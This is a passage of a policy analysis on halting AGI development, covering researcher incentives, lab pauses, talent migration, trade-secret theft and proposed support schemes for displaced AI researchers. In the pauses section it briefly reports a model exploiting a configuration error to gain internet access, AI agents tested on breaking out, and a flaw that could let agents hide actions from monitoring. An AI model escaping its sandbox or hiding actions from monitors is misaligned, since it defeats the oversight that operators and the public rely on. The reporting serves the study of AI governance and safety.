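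Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count of the signatures by Andrew Trask, who took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96 percent of the staff at these companies had not signed, but many worked in sales or administration and some may never have seen the letter, so not signing doesn't mean they disagreed. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and noticed that Elon Musk's company xAI was conspicuously missing.

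The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In the test-ban debates, by contrast, serving laboratory directors were among the main opponents of restraint. But the signatories gave up little by signing, as OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

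The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

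Roughly 4 percent signed this letter, compared with the 90 percent who signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. The difference suggests that staff mobilize much more readily when their own jobs and shares are in immediate danger. It doesn't show that AI staff care more about their company than about safety, because the 2023 letter responded to an emergency at one company of 770 people.

The 2026 letter is evidence that many influential AI researchers would accept a slowdown that also bound their competitors, or at least want the government to be able to arrange one. It gives little evidence of whether they would accept a halt to their own project while others continued. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company will not slow its development alone. A state project that existed to beat a rival country would face the same difficulty, and its staff could honestly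 argue that stopping alone would be dangerous.

### Who leaves and who remains

Some AI company employees have given up good jobs over their concerns. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, citing surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her case suggests that some researchers would refuse to join a state AGI project.

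Equity did not keep everyone quiet either. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticize the company, which later dropped the demand. Axios' *First look* reported that he had since co-written a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

These departures show that some staff favor restraint, but people who leave can no longer argue for it internally. Several well-known supporters of a complete test ban had likewise already left the weapons laboratories. A state project that recruited people who believed in winning a race and lost those who changed their minds could end up with a more committed workforce than the AI industry as a whole.

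Dismissals can have a similar effect. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and had been raising concerns about designs that could make AI harder to understand.

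OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. Either way, other employees may become more careful about talking to outside experts. Staff of a state project would have even more reason to keep quiet, because disclosing secrets could mean prison.

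### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed the training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

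No public staff revolt followed any of these pauses. This suggests that AI workers won't fight every interruption, but these staff had little reason to resist. They kept their jobs and their equity continued to vest. OpenAI's staff also had urgent work, because the company used the September pause to strengthen its defenses and test them by having teams of AI agents try to break out. A pause that prevented a worse accident might also have protected the value of their shares.

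Anthropic's transfer is closer to what a government would have to do after a halt, because it gave people different work. But it moved only 150 engineers, less than 3 percent of its staff of about 5,300, and they stayed with the same employer. Many of their skills would have been useful in the new jobs. A permanently closed project would still need people to guard its model weights and check that nobody had restarted training, but that work could not employ thousands of researchers.

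The 1958 testing moratorium is a better guide to what happens when a pause drags on, since President Kennedy eventually argued that he could not keep good scientists waiting for tests that might never happen. An AI pause of six months or a year would provide more evidence than the short ones have. Useful signs would include how many researchers left, whether managers proposed exceptions, and whether staff became more confident, without new evidence, that the danger had passed.

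The decision to restart would again depend heavily on what the staff said. On 22 October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

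### If AI does most of the research

All of this assumes that a project needs a large human workforce. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. So far, Anthropic's staff has still grown, by about 170 percent in a year, as the company expanded. But a state project with a fixed goal and no customers might not need to expand.

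Suppose automation let such a project cut its research staff from 2,000 to 200. Far fewer people would lose their jobs in a halt, and threatening to resign would be less effective if AI systems could do most of the work. The staff would also find it harder to force a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause, but that safeguard is weaker if only a few engineers remain and they no longer follow the research in detail.

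The pressure to continue would then come mainly from other people. Managers would still have positions to defend, and the agency in charge would have a budget and a reputation to protect. Suppliers could have the most money at stake. Anthropic, for example, has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, which is about $170 million per employee. Its large contracts are with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom. According to Mint, some of its suppliers are also investors, so they would lose both a customer and the value of their shares.

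A state project would probably sign similar contracts, and the multiyear agreements that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would encourage this. Data centers and chip factories also employ people in specific states and districts, which gives their owners allies in Congress. Government contracts normally let officials cancel them and pay the supplier's costs, so a halt would be legally possible but expensive. When the Super Collider closed, the Energy Department expected to spend more than twice as much on ending subcontracts as on its staff's severance and benefits. An AGI project would have few staff and very large computing bills, so its contract costs would exceed its staff costs by a much wider margin.

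## Where AI researchers would go and what they would take with them

Apollo's engineers lost their jobs just as every likely employer was cutting back. If a state AGI project shut down, its researchers would probably find new jobs easily, because AI companies have been competing fiercely to hire people like them.

### The job market in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the press reported that Meta was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making offers. According to Huxiu, Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) repeats a report that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, lured an intern with a $20 million package.

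Chinese pay has risen quickly too. Doctoral interns in the main AI teams at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day (roughly $700 to $830), according to 智能涌现's article on the hiring race, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Two years earlier the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite pay at up to 20 million yuan a year, but the 智能涌现 article reports that a few people in each company's model team earn more than 100 million.

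Researchers also change employers often. By one count in Huxiu, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. By the same count, the median researcher at Anthropic had been in the job only 0.8 years, but mostly because the company was growing. Its research staff grew by about 150 percent, so at least 60 percent of them must have been new.

Some researchers who leave start companies. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, and investors valued it at about $32 billion in 2025 although it had no product to sell, according to the Croatian news report *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela* (tportal). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which was valued at $12 billion by July 2025. Within seven months, three of its co-founders had left, one to join Meta and two to return to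 OpenAI.

American law does little to slow these moves. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces such clauses if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was barring some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay.

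Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025 but spared its newest research group. A researcher with recent experience of training large models would still have had many jobs to choose from.

### If only the state project stops

If the United States closed its state project and left private companies alone, those companies could hire most of the researchers at several times their government pay, so few would suffer hardship. The researchers would take their knowledge with them.

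How much the researchers' knowledge would matter depends on how far ahead the project was. If it trailed OpenAI, its staff would have little to teach OpenAI. But a government would presumably build such a project to lead, perhaps using much of the country's computing power. If the project was a year ahead and its researchers scattered among five companies, each company would gain part of that lead, so shutting down a dangerous program would speed up AI development at all five.

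Secrecy rules would only partly stop researchers from taking knowledge with them. A former employee can obey the law by refusing to describe a classified experiment, but he will still remember that it failed. When his new colleagues propose the same experiment, he will argue for a different one, and nobody could prosecute him for making that argument.

### If all frontier work stops

A halt that covered every laboratory would remove these jobs. Researchers could still work in ordinary software, in finance, or in applied AI, fitting existing models to a particular business. A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* said senior AI roles paid $300,000 to $650,000 a year in early 2026. That would be a painful cut for someone at OpenAI, where stock pay alone averaged $1.5 million in 2025, but it would leave them far better off than a Russian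 physicist on $50 a month.

The recruiter's figures might no longer apply after a halt, because thousands of researchers would be looking for work at once and AI already does much of the programming they might turn to. But companies that could no longer wait for a better model might hire more people to get the most out of the existing ones.

Finance was a fairly safe destination for the Super Collider's physicists because banks had no use for particle accelerators, but it would be less safe for AI researchers. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought thousands of AI chips for its own trading research. A government enforcing a general halt would therefore need to know how hedge funds were using their computers.

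A halt is harder to manage if other countries keep developing AI, because researchers could go abroad to continue their work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next closest developer would catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese halt. Some researchers would be tempted to leave even with a good job at home, because they care about the research itself or think it is the most important work in history.

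The effect of outside job offers therefore depends on the job. A researcher who can move to another frontier laboratory loses the reason to resist a halt, but takes along the knowledge the halt was supposed to contain. A job at a hospital software company would spread very little of that knowledge, but it may not be attractive enough to keep the researcher from resisting or emigrating.

### What a leaver carries

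AI researchers talk about the "recipe" for a model. According to 智能涌现, this includes the model's size, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and various tricks. Companies rarely publish all of it, and some of it is tacit knowledge of the kind that made bomb designers hard to replace. A leaver may also take files:

| What leaves | How it travels | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
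| Research ideas | In memory; many are already public | Chips and engineers to test them |
| Training recipe | Partly in memory, partly in documents | Chips, data and a team to adapt it |
| Knowledge of what failed | In memory | A research program that it can save from mistakes |
| Stolen code | In files | Similar hardware and people who understand the code |
| Stolen model weights | In very large files | Enough chips to run the model |

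Knowing what failed can save a lot of time and money. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to train a model, only one works, and each full trial costs $20 million (invented figures). A buyer who tries them in random order will need 5.5 trials on average, at a cost of $110 million. If a recruit remembers which one worked, the buyer needs only one trial and saves an average of $90 million and several months. But a buyer with only $1 million still could not afford that trial.

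ByteDance seems to have made this kind of saving. 智能涌现 credits a breakthrough in its image and video models to Zhou Chang, whom it hired from Alibaba in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. Like the American laboratory that hired a cyclotron expert in the 1930s, ByteDance was missing very little, since it already had the chips, the data and a large staff.

Computing power is harder to acquire from a recruit. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An Nvidia B200, a leading AI chip in 2025, can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second at half its top speed. The time one chip would need is

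10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 5,100 days.

A hundred chips could therefore reach the limit in under two months. A run 500 times larger, about the scale of the biggest in 2025, would take nearly 26,000 chips for 100 days. A recruit can't bring that many chips with him, and a purchase that large is hard to hide.

A recipe that makes training three times as efficient lets a buyer's existing 100 chips do the work of 300. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the scale of training, because as methods improve, models can become more capable under the same limit on training operations.

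Someone who stole weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not have to pay for the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a single server with eight B200s. The thief could not serve millions of customers, but he could run the model privately with its safeguards removed. For most buyers, the weights would be worth far more than a researcher. Theft of weights is also easier to prevent than the loss of what researchers know, because nobody can memorize a terabyte and security staff can watch for large transfers.

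### How quickly the knowledge ages

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A researcher who spends six months on paid leave could therefore return to find an open model as good as the one he last worked on. By contrast, bomb designs from the 1940s stayed valuable to buyers for decades.

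The four-month gap is in performance, though, and knowledge may spread more slowly. An open developer can catch up partly by training on the answers of a rival's model, without learning how the rival built it. That method would not work against a state project that kept its models on its own computers, so the project's secrets could last much longer.

How quickly researchers' knowledge goes out of date also depends on whether other people continue the research. Former staff fall behind within months if only their project stops, but if every laboratory stops, what they knew on the last day remains the state of the art, except for whatever open developers had still to catch up on. A general halt would therefore keep dispersed experts valuable for the longest time, and someone who left in the first week might still be worth recruiting five years later.

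AI may also reduce the researchers' value, because a buyer with a capable research model would need fewer recruits. Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. But the model would lack information about which of a closed laboratory's secret experiments had failed, so it would have to repeat them, which takes chips. Automation therefore makes the weights and computing power more important relative to the people.

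### Lawful moves between the United States and China

AI researchers can legally change employers and move to another country, and several senior researchers have recently done both. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead ByteDance's model research, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Zhou Hao, who had worked on Google's Gemini models, joined Alibaba in January 2026. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) notes that returnees are still fairly few but that many hold important posts.

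Three headhunting firms said they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in twelve months, up from a handful the year before, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*, which relays a Financial Times report. Tencent hired roughly as many from a single ByteDance team, so a lot of know-how spreads without crossing a border.

Broader figures point the same way. *The Economist* studied Chinese authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who had taken postgraduate degrees abroad. In 2019, 12 percent had gone home, and by 2025 the share was 28 percent, Liu reports. The research center Carnegie China examined 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference:

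| Where the researchers worked | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |

These shares come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The main cause seems to be that fewer Chinese graduates leave. According to InfoCom, 69 percent of those with a first degree from China worked there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Conference authors are also a loose match for the people a state AGI project would employ. Many are students or professors who have never trained a frontier model, and companies keep much of their best work out of conferences.

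China has had less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Most of an American project's staff would probably be hard for China to recruit, but those with family there might not be. Liu and VietNamNet both list visa difficulties among the reasons researchers go home, so American immigration rules could push out the people the government fears losing.

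### China's limits on travel

China also worries about losing experts and has returned to something like the Soviet approach. In 2026 it began requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before traveling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide who needs approval based on rank and how much the person's work matters to the country. By September some spouses and children also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

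A broader rule took effect on 15 September. It allows exit bans for people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security", as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes it.

The Business Times reported that Chinese officials grew more afraid of losing technology and experts after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, although the travel limits are not necessarily linked to that deal. Manus had moved to Singapore in July 2025, before Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for it. According to Liu, Chinese regulators thought Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data with it. They reportedly barred two of its leaders from leaving China, and the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

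Travel limits are one of the state's own controls, the fourth link in the leakage chain, and may stop some people from leaving. They could also backfire. Bloomberg's reporters, whose articles both Singapore newspapers carried, pointed out that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

### Theft and the courts

The clearest theft case involves Linwei Ding, who had a good job at Google, where he had worked as a software engineer since 2019. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At the time, a young Chinese company was discussing making him its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. While he was away promoting his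 company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be in the office.

The stolen pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He is not known to have taken a model's weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company that claimed experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Replicating it would still have been an enormous task, because he would have had to buy or make the chips.

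A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

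Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

A sentence that short may not deter someone who expects to become rich. Ding's case also resembles the older case of A. Q. Khan more than that of a jobless scientist. Ding stole while he worked at Google, so severance pay or a research grant would not have stopped him, but closer monitoring of his uploads might have.

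Companies have found it hard to prove that a rival benefited from secrets taken by a departing employee. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information with them. A judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026. She found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him (Reuters, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). xAI had also sued a former employee separately (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

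The ruling cleared OpenAI of xAI's allegations, but interviews can still leak technical details. 智能涌现 calls them the most common way for such details to leak in China, because some candidates explain how their current team works before they change jobs. Most of these conversations leave no file that a court could examine.

### People or chips

People who worry about experts dispersing can point to what companies pay them. Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips in 2025, and it still thought it needed to spend fortunes on researchers. A Chinese headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pre-training effort, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. If skill is that rare, a foreign government with a big data center and a mediocre team could gain years by hiring ten of the right people. They could tell it which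 expensive mistakes to avoid, and a general halt would keep their advice from going out of date. Better methods would also let the government do more with fewer chips, perhaps few enough to escape the inspectors.

The case for focusing on chips is that researchers cannot train a frontier model without them. A terrorist group that recruited all 200 of those people could not do it, any more than al-Qaeda could build a bomb after talking to a Pakistani engineer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, whose control made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips are expensive and specialized, and few companies can make them. China's market suggests that money and computing power are scarcer than talent. By a recruiter's estimate in ChinaTechNews, only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training,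 so the headhunter's 200 leaders would be more than 16 for each.

A weakness of the uranium comparison is that AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied. Anyone can download an open model for free, and a stolen closed model could be copied as easily. A group with one server can't train a frontier model, but it can run one that somebody else trained, and it may need only an ordinary programmer to do so.

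The chip argument is the stronger one for terrorists and poor states, but it doesn't rule out the few buyers that already have large data centers. For them, an experienced researcher may well be the scarcest thing they can buy. China is the obvious example, but it trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, so hiring someone who left an American project would more often save it months than years. A country that has bought tens of thousands of chips but has few people who know how to use them would probably gain more.

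## Support schemes for AI researchers after a halt

A government that halted AGI work could pay its former researchers to do other work, as the ISTC paid Soviet weapons experts. Scher and colleagues briefly raise the idea in a detailed draft agreement for an international halt, published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

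### What the draft agreement asks of researchers

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. It would limit research as well as the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 100 chips could do what originally took 24,300.

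Article VIII covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored sites, and better ways to design or make AI chips. An international office would classify such research as controlled (legal under monitoring) or banned. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain legal.

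Article IX deals with the researchers. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to people in neighboring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, while each researcher's own government watched for misconduct. The officials could also track where these people worked and place auditors in former AI laboratories.

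The incentives are much vaguer. Article IX provides for penalties but not for pay. In their notes, Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for tracking experts' jobs and for offering incentives alongside penalties, since the agreement might put experts out of work. They also cite the US hiring of German rocket engineers after 1945 as an example of controlling researchers by "simply paying them well".

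The ISTC is an imperfect precedent because its participants usually kept their jobs at weapons institutes and worked on ISTC projects part-time. A scheme for AI researchers would have to replace a full-time career that had become illegal.

### How many researchers there are

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the contributors that six developers had credited on a recent model:

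| Developer | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Google | 1,135 |
| Meta | 559 |
| OpenAI | 470 |
| Three Chinese developers | 544 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They then nearly doubled the total to account for companies that don't publish a usable list, such as Anthropic and xAI. The figure is probably too low now because these companies have hired quickly.

The number of people critical to frontier development is likely in the hundreds, according to the same notes. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

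Few researchers would need a support scheme if only a state project closed, because private companies would hire most of them. The case for a scheme is much stronger after a general halt.

### Plans that keep researchers at work

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China would slow AI development but not stop it, so many researchers could stay in the field. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends publishing nearly all research and guarding the model weights. Foreign buyers could then read most of what a departing researcher knew for free.

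The supplement gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Keep research at a secure site, but let staff come and go | 47% |
| Keep researchers at the site and block communication | 14% |

The paper disclaims expertise in security, but it predicts that departing staff would be the main source of leaks in the second arrangement. The third arrangement would be stricter than a Soviet closed city.

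A short pause might not require public money either. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary ban on improving the most capable models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models. The companies would still have customers and could keep paying their staff. An older post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, recommends that companies offer paid leave to employees unhappy about a pause and keep an up-to-date plan for moving staff into new roles.

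Others doubt that governments would agree to a halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it, and that joint safety research might succeed where other initiatives fail. If so, governments may need to fund joint research before they need a scheme for unemployed researchers.

### What a scheme would cost

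Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, close to the annual cost of stockpile stewardship in 1999. It is less than 1 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The salaries in the table below are assumptions, but the third row also includes OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025.

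| Who receives support | Pay per person | Cost per year | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 critical researchers | $1 million | $0.5 billion | 0.07% |
| 5,000 technical staff | $1 million | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 5,000, with stock pay replaced | $2.5 million | $12.5 billion | 1.7% |
| 70,000 conference attendees | $100,000 | $7 billion | 1.0% |
| 70,000 conference attendees | $1 million | $70 billion | 9.7% |

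Compensating people for shares they already hold could cost far more than the basic scheme. If a halt cut Anthropic's share price to half its June 2026 level, holders of the company's options would lose about $50 billion, enough to fund the basic scheme for ten years.

The scheme would be harder to fund than the comparison with capital spending suggests. The $725 billion belongs to the companies, which might spend much less after a halt. Congress would have to use public money or impose a levy on companies that still sold AI services. Million-dollar salaries for AI researchers would probably be even less popular with voters than the grants to Russian scientists were, especially if those voters had lost their own jobs to AI.

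The scheme costs much more per person whose behavior it changes than per person it pays. Suppose that 4 percent of the 5,000 researchers, or 200 people, would otherwise join forbidden projects, and that the pay halves this number, roughly the effect that Western grants may have had in Russia. The scheme then stops 100 people, at $50 million each per year. At the same rates, a scheme limited to 500 critical researchers would stop ten people at the same cost per person, but each of them would be worth much more to a forbidden project.

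A foreign government could also outbid the scheme. Offering ten researchers $20 million each would cost $200 million, or 4 percent of what the scheme spends in a year. Support is more likely to keep researchers who would rather stay in their own country but need a good job.

### Who would qualify

GAO found that the American program meant to create civilian jobs for Soviet weapons experts paid many people who claimed no weapons experience. An AI scheme could avoid much of this problem because AI companies have better records. Officials could use payrolls and code logs to identify who had worked on training methods, and access records to identify who could start a large training run, instead of relying on applicants' accounts of their past work.

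The government would have to secure AI companies' staff records before the companies shut down or reorganized. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) recommends inventories of technical talent so that agencies can find help in an AI-related national security crisis. It finds that most of the necessary expertise is outside government. The same inventories could identify researchers to support after a halt, and the government could hire some of them to inspect data centers or test existing models.

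The scheme could reward people for joining dangerous work. Officials could largely prevent this by excluding anyone who joined after a cut-off date, set before anyone knew about the scheme. But at a company that has hired as fast as Anthropic, a cut-off a year before the halt could exclude more than half of the researchers, apart from those who qualified through an earlier job, and the newest recruits may know the latest methods. Few people would join an AI company just to qualify anyway, because a million dollars a year is less than OpenAI's average stock pay.

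Replacing lost equity would make the objection stronger. If employees knew that taxpayers would cover their losses in a halt, they would have less reason to resist one, but also less reason to avoid a company whose work might lead to one. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests the cheaper solution of paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value if the company stops improving its models. A state AGI project that paid ordinary salaries would already do this.

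### What the money would pay for

A salary can start within weeks, while a project grant takes longer but gives officials more control over the research. An AI scheme could avoid the ISTC's slow start by paying temporary salaries first, then moving people to grants or permanent jobs as these become available.

Civilian research is the safer choice. Researchers could adapt existing models to drug discovery or materials science, both of which Article VIII permits. But the work might not appeal to those who wanted to build the most capable AI in the world, and hospitals don't have jobs for 5,000 experts in training large models.

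Safety research would interest more of the former AI developers and use more of their skills. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that human alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are "too scarce and slow", and expresses the hope that AI will do much of this work. Recruiting thousands of former developers would ease the scarcity, although many would need time to learn the field.

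Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models on people's judgments, partly to make AI safer, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Under the draft agreement, officials could put such work in the controlled category and inspect it. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work. This would also create a serious risk for the funding agency, because its own government could end up funding banned research.

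Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. At $5 billion a year, 20 years of support would cost $100 billion. Ending support after two or three years would be cheaper, but after a general halt the researchers' knowledge would still be valuable. Officials could reduce each researcher's pay once they settle into another career, instead of ending everyone's support on the same day. They should also state the terms at the start, since confusion over severance money helped cause the South African dispute.

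### Secrecy and surveillance

People who took the money would probably have to promise not to do banned research and to report any job change. Article IX would also give them a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. The promise of secrecy would need an exception for whistleblowers, because Article X cancels any contract term that limits protected disclosures about violations.

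Some proposals are much more intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking key researchers' locations and affiliations and monitoring their computers. A researcher might accept this in return for a salary, but his consent would mean less if the government had just outlawed his profession. For some researchers, interviews by foreign officials could be worse. A Chinese-born researcher in California might reasonably fear what a Chinese interviewer could do to her parents, even with an American official in the room.

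Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that uncontrolled development is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivaled power. They also suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. If their forecast is right, this is a reasonable defense of a halt, but it does not show that a government needs to monitor a researcher's laptop when it could monitor the chips instead.

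In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to dissolve the AI laboratories and make it illegal to pay or train AI researchers. Such a ban would rule out most paid safety research. Someone defending the plan replied that restricting what researchers can tell one another would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

### Researchers in other countries

The older essay *We're not ready* warns that if only some countries impose a pause, many researchers may move elsewhere to continue their work. Rich members of the agreement could fund researchers in poorer member countries, much as foreign donors funded weapons scientists through the ISTC. This would be harder in a country outside the agreement, because a government that wanted to build advanced AI would be unlikely to let foreigners pay its best researchers to stop.

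Members could offer those researchers jobs and residence abroad instead. Article X already includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But MIRI's *Summary* lists visa bans among the possible penalties for a country that tries to build superintelligence. Such a ban would need to exempt ordinary researchers, or it would keep out the people the members most wanted to recruit.

### Teams that could restart

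Support could preserve a team that could resume the old work. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, reports a similar criticism of the AI Futures plan by Tom Davidson. He worries about "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of computing power that companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down. A well-paid safety institute full of former AI developers would pose a similar risk, with skilled people in place of computing power.

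The simplest precaution is to pay individuals and spread them among universities, companies and public agencies. The ISTC's grants often did the opposite, which kept experts under their institutes' supervision. AI researchers need less such supervision if governments already control the chips. The draft agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

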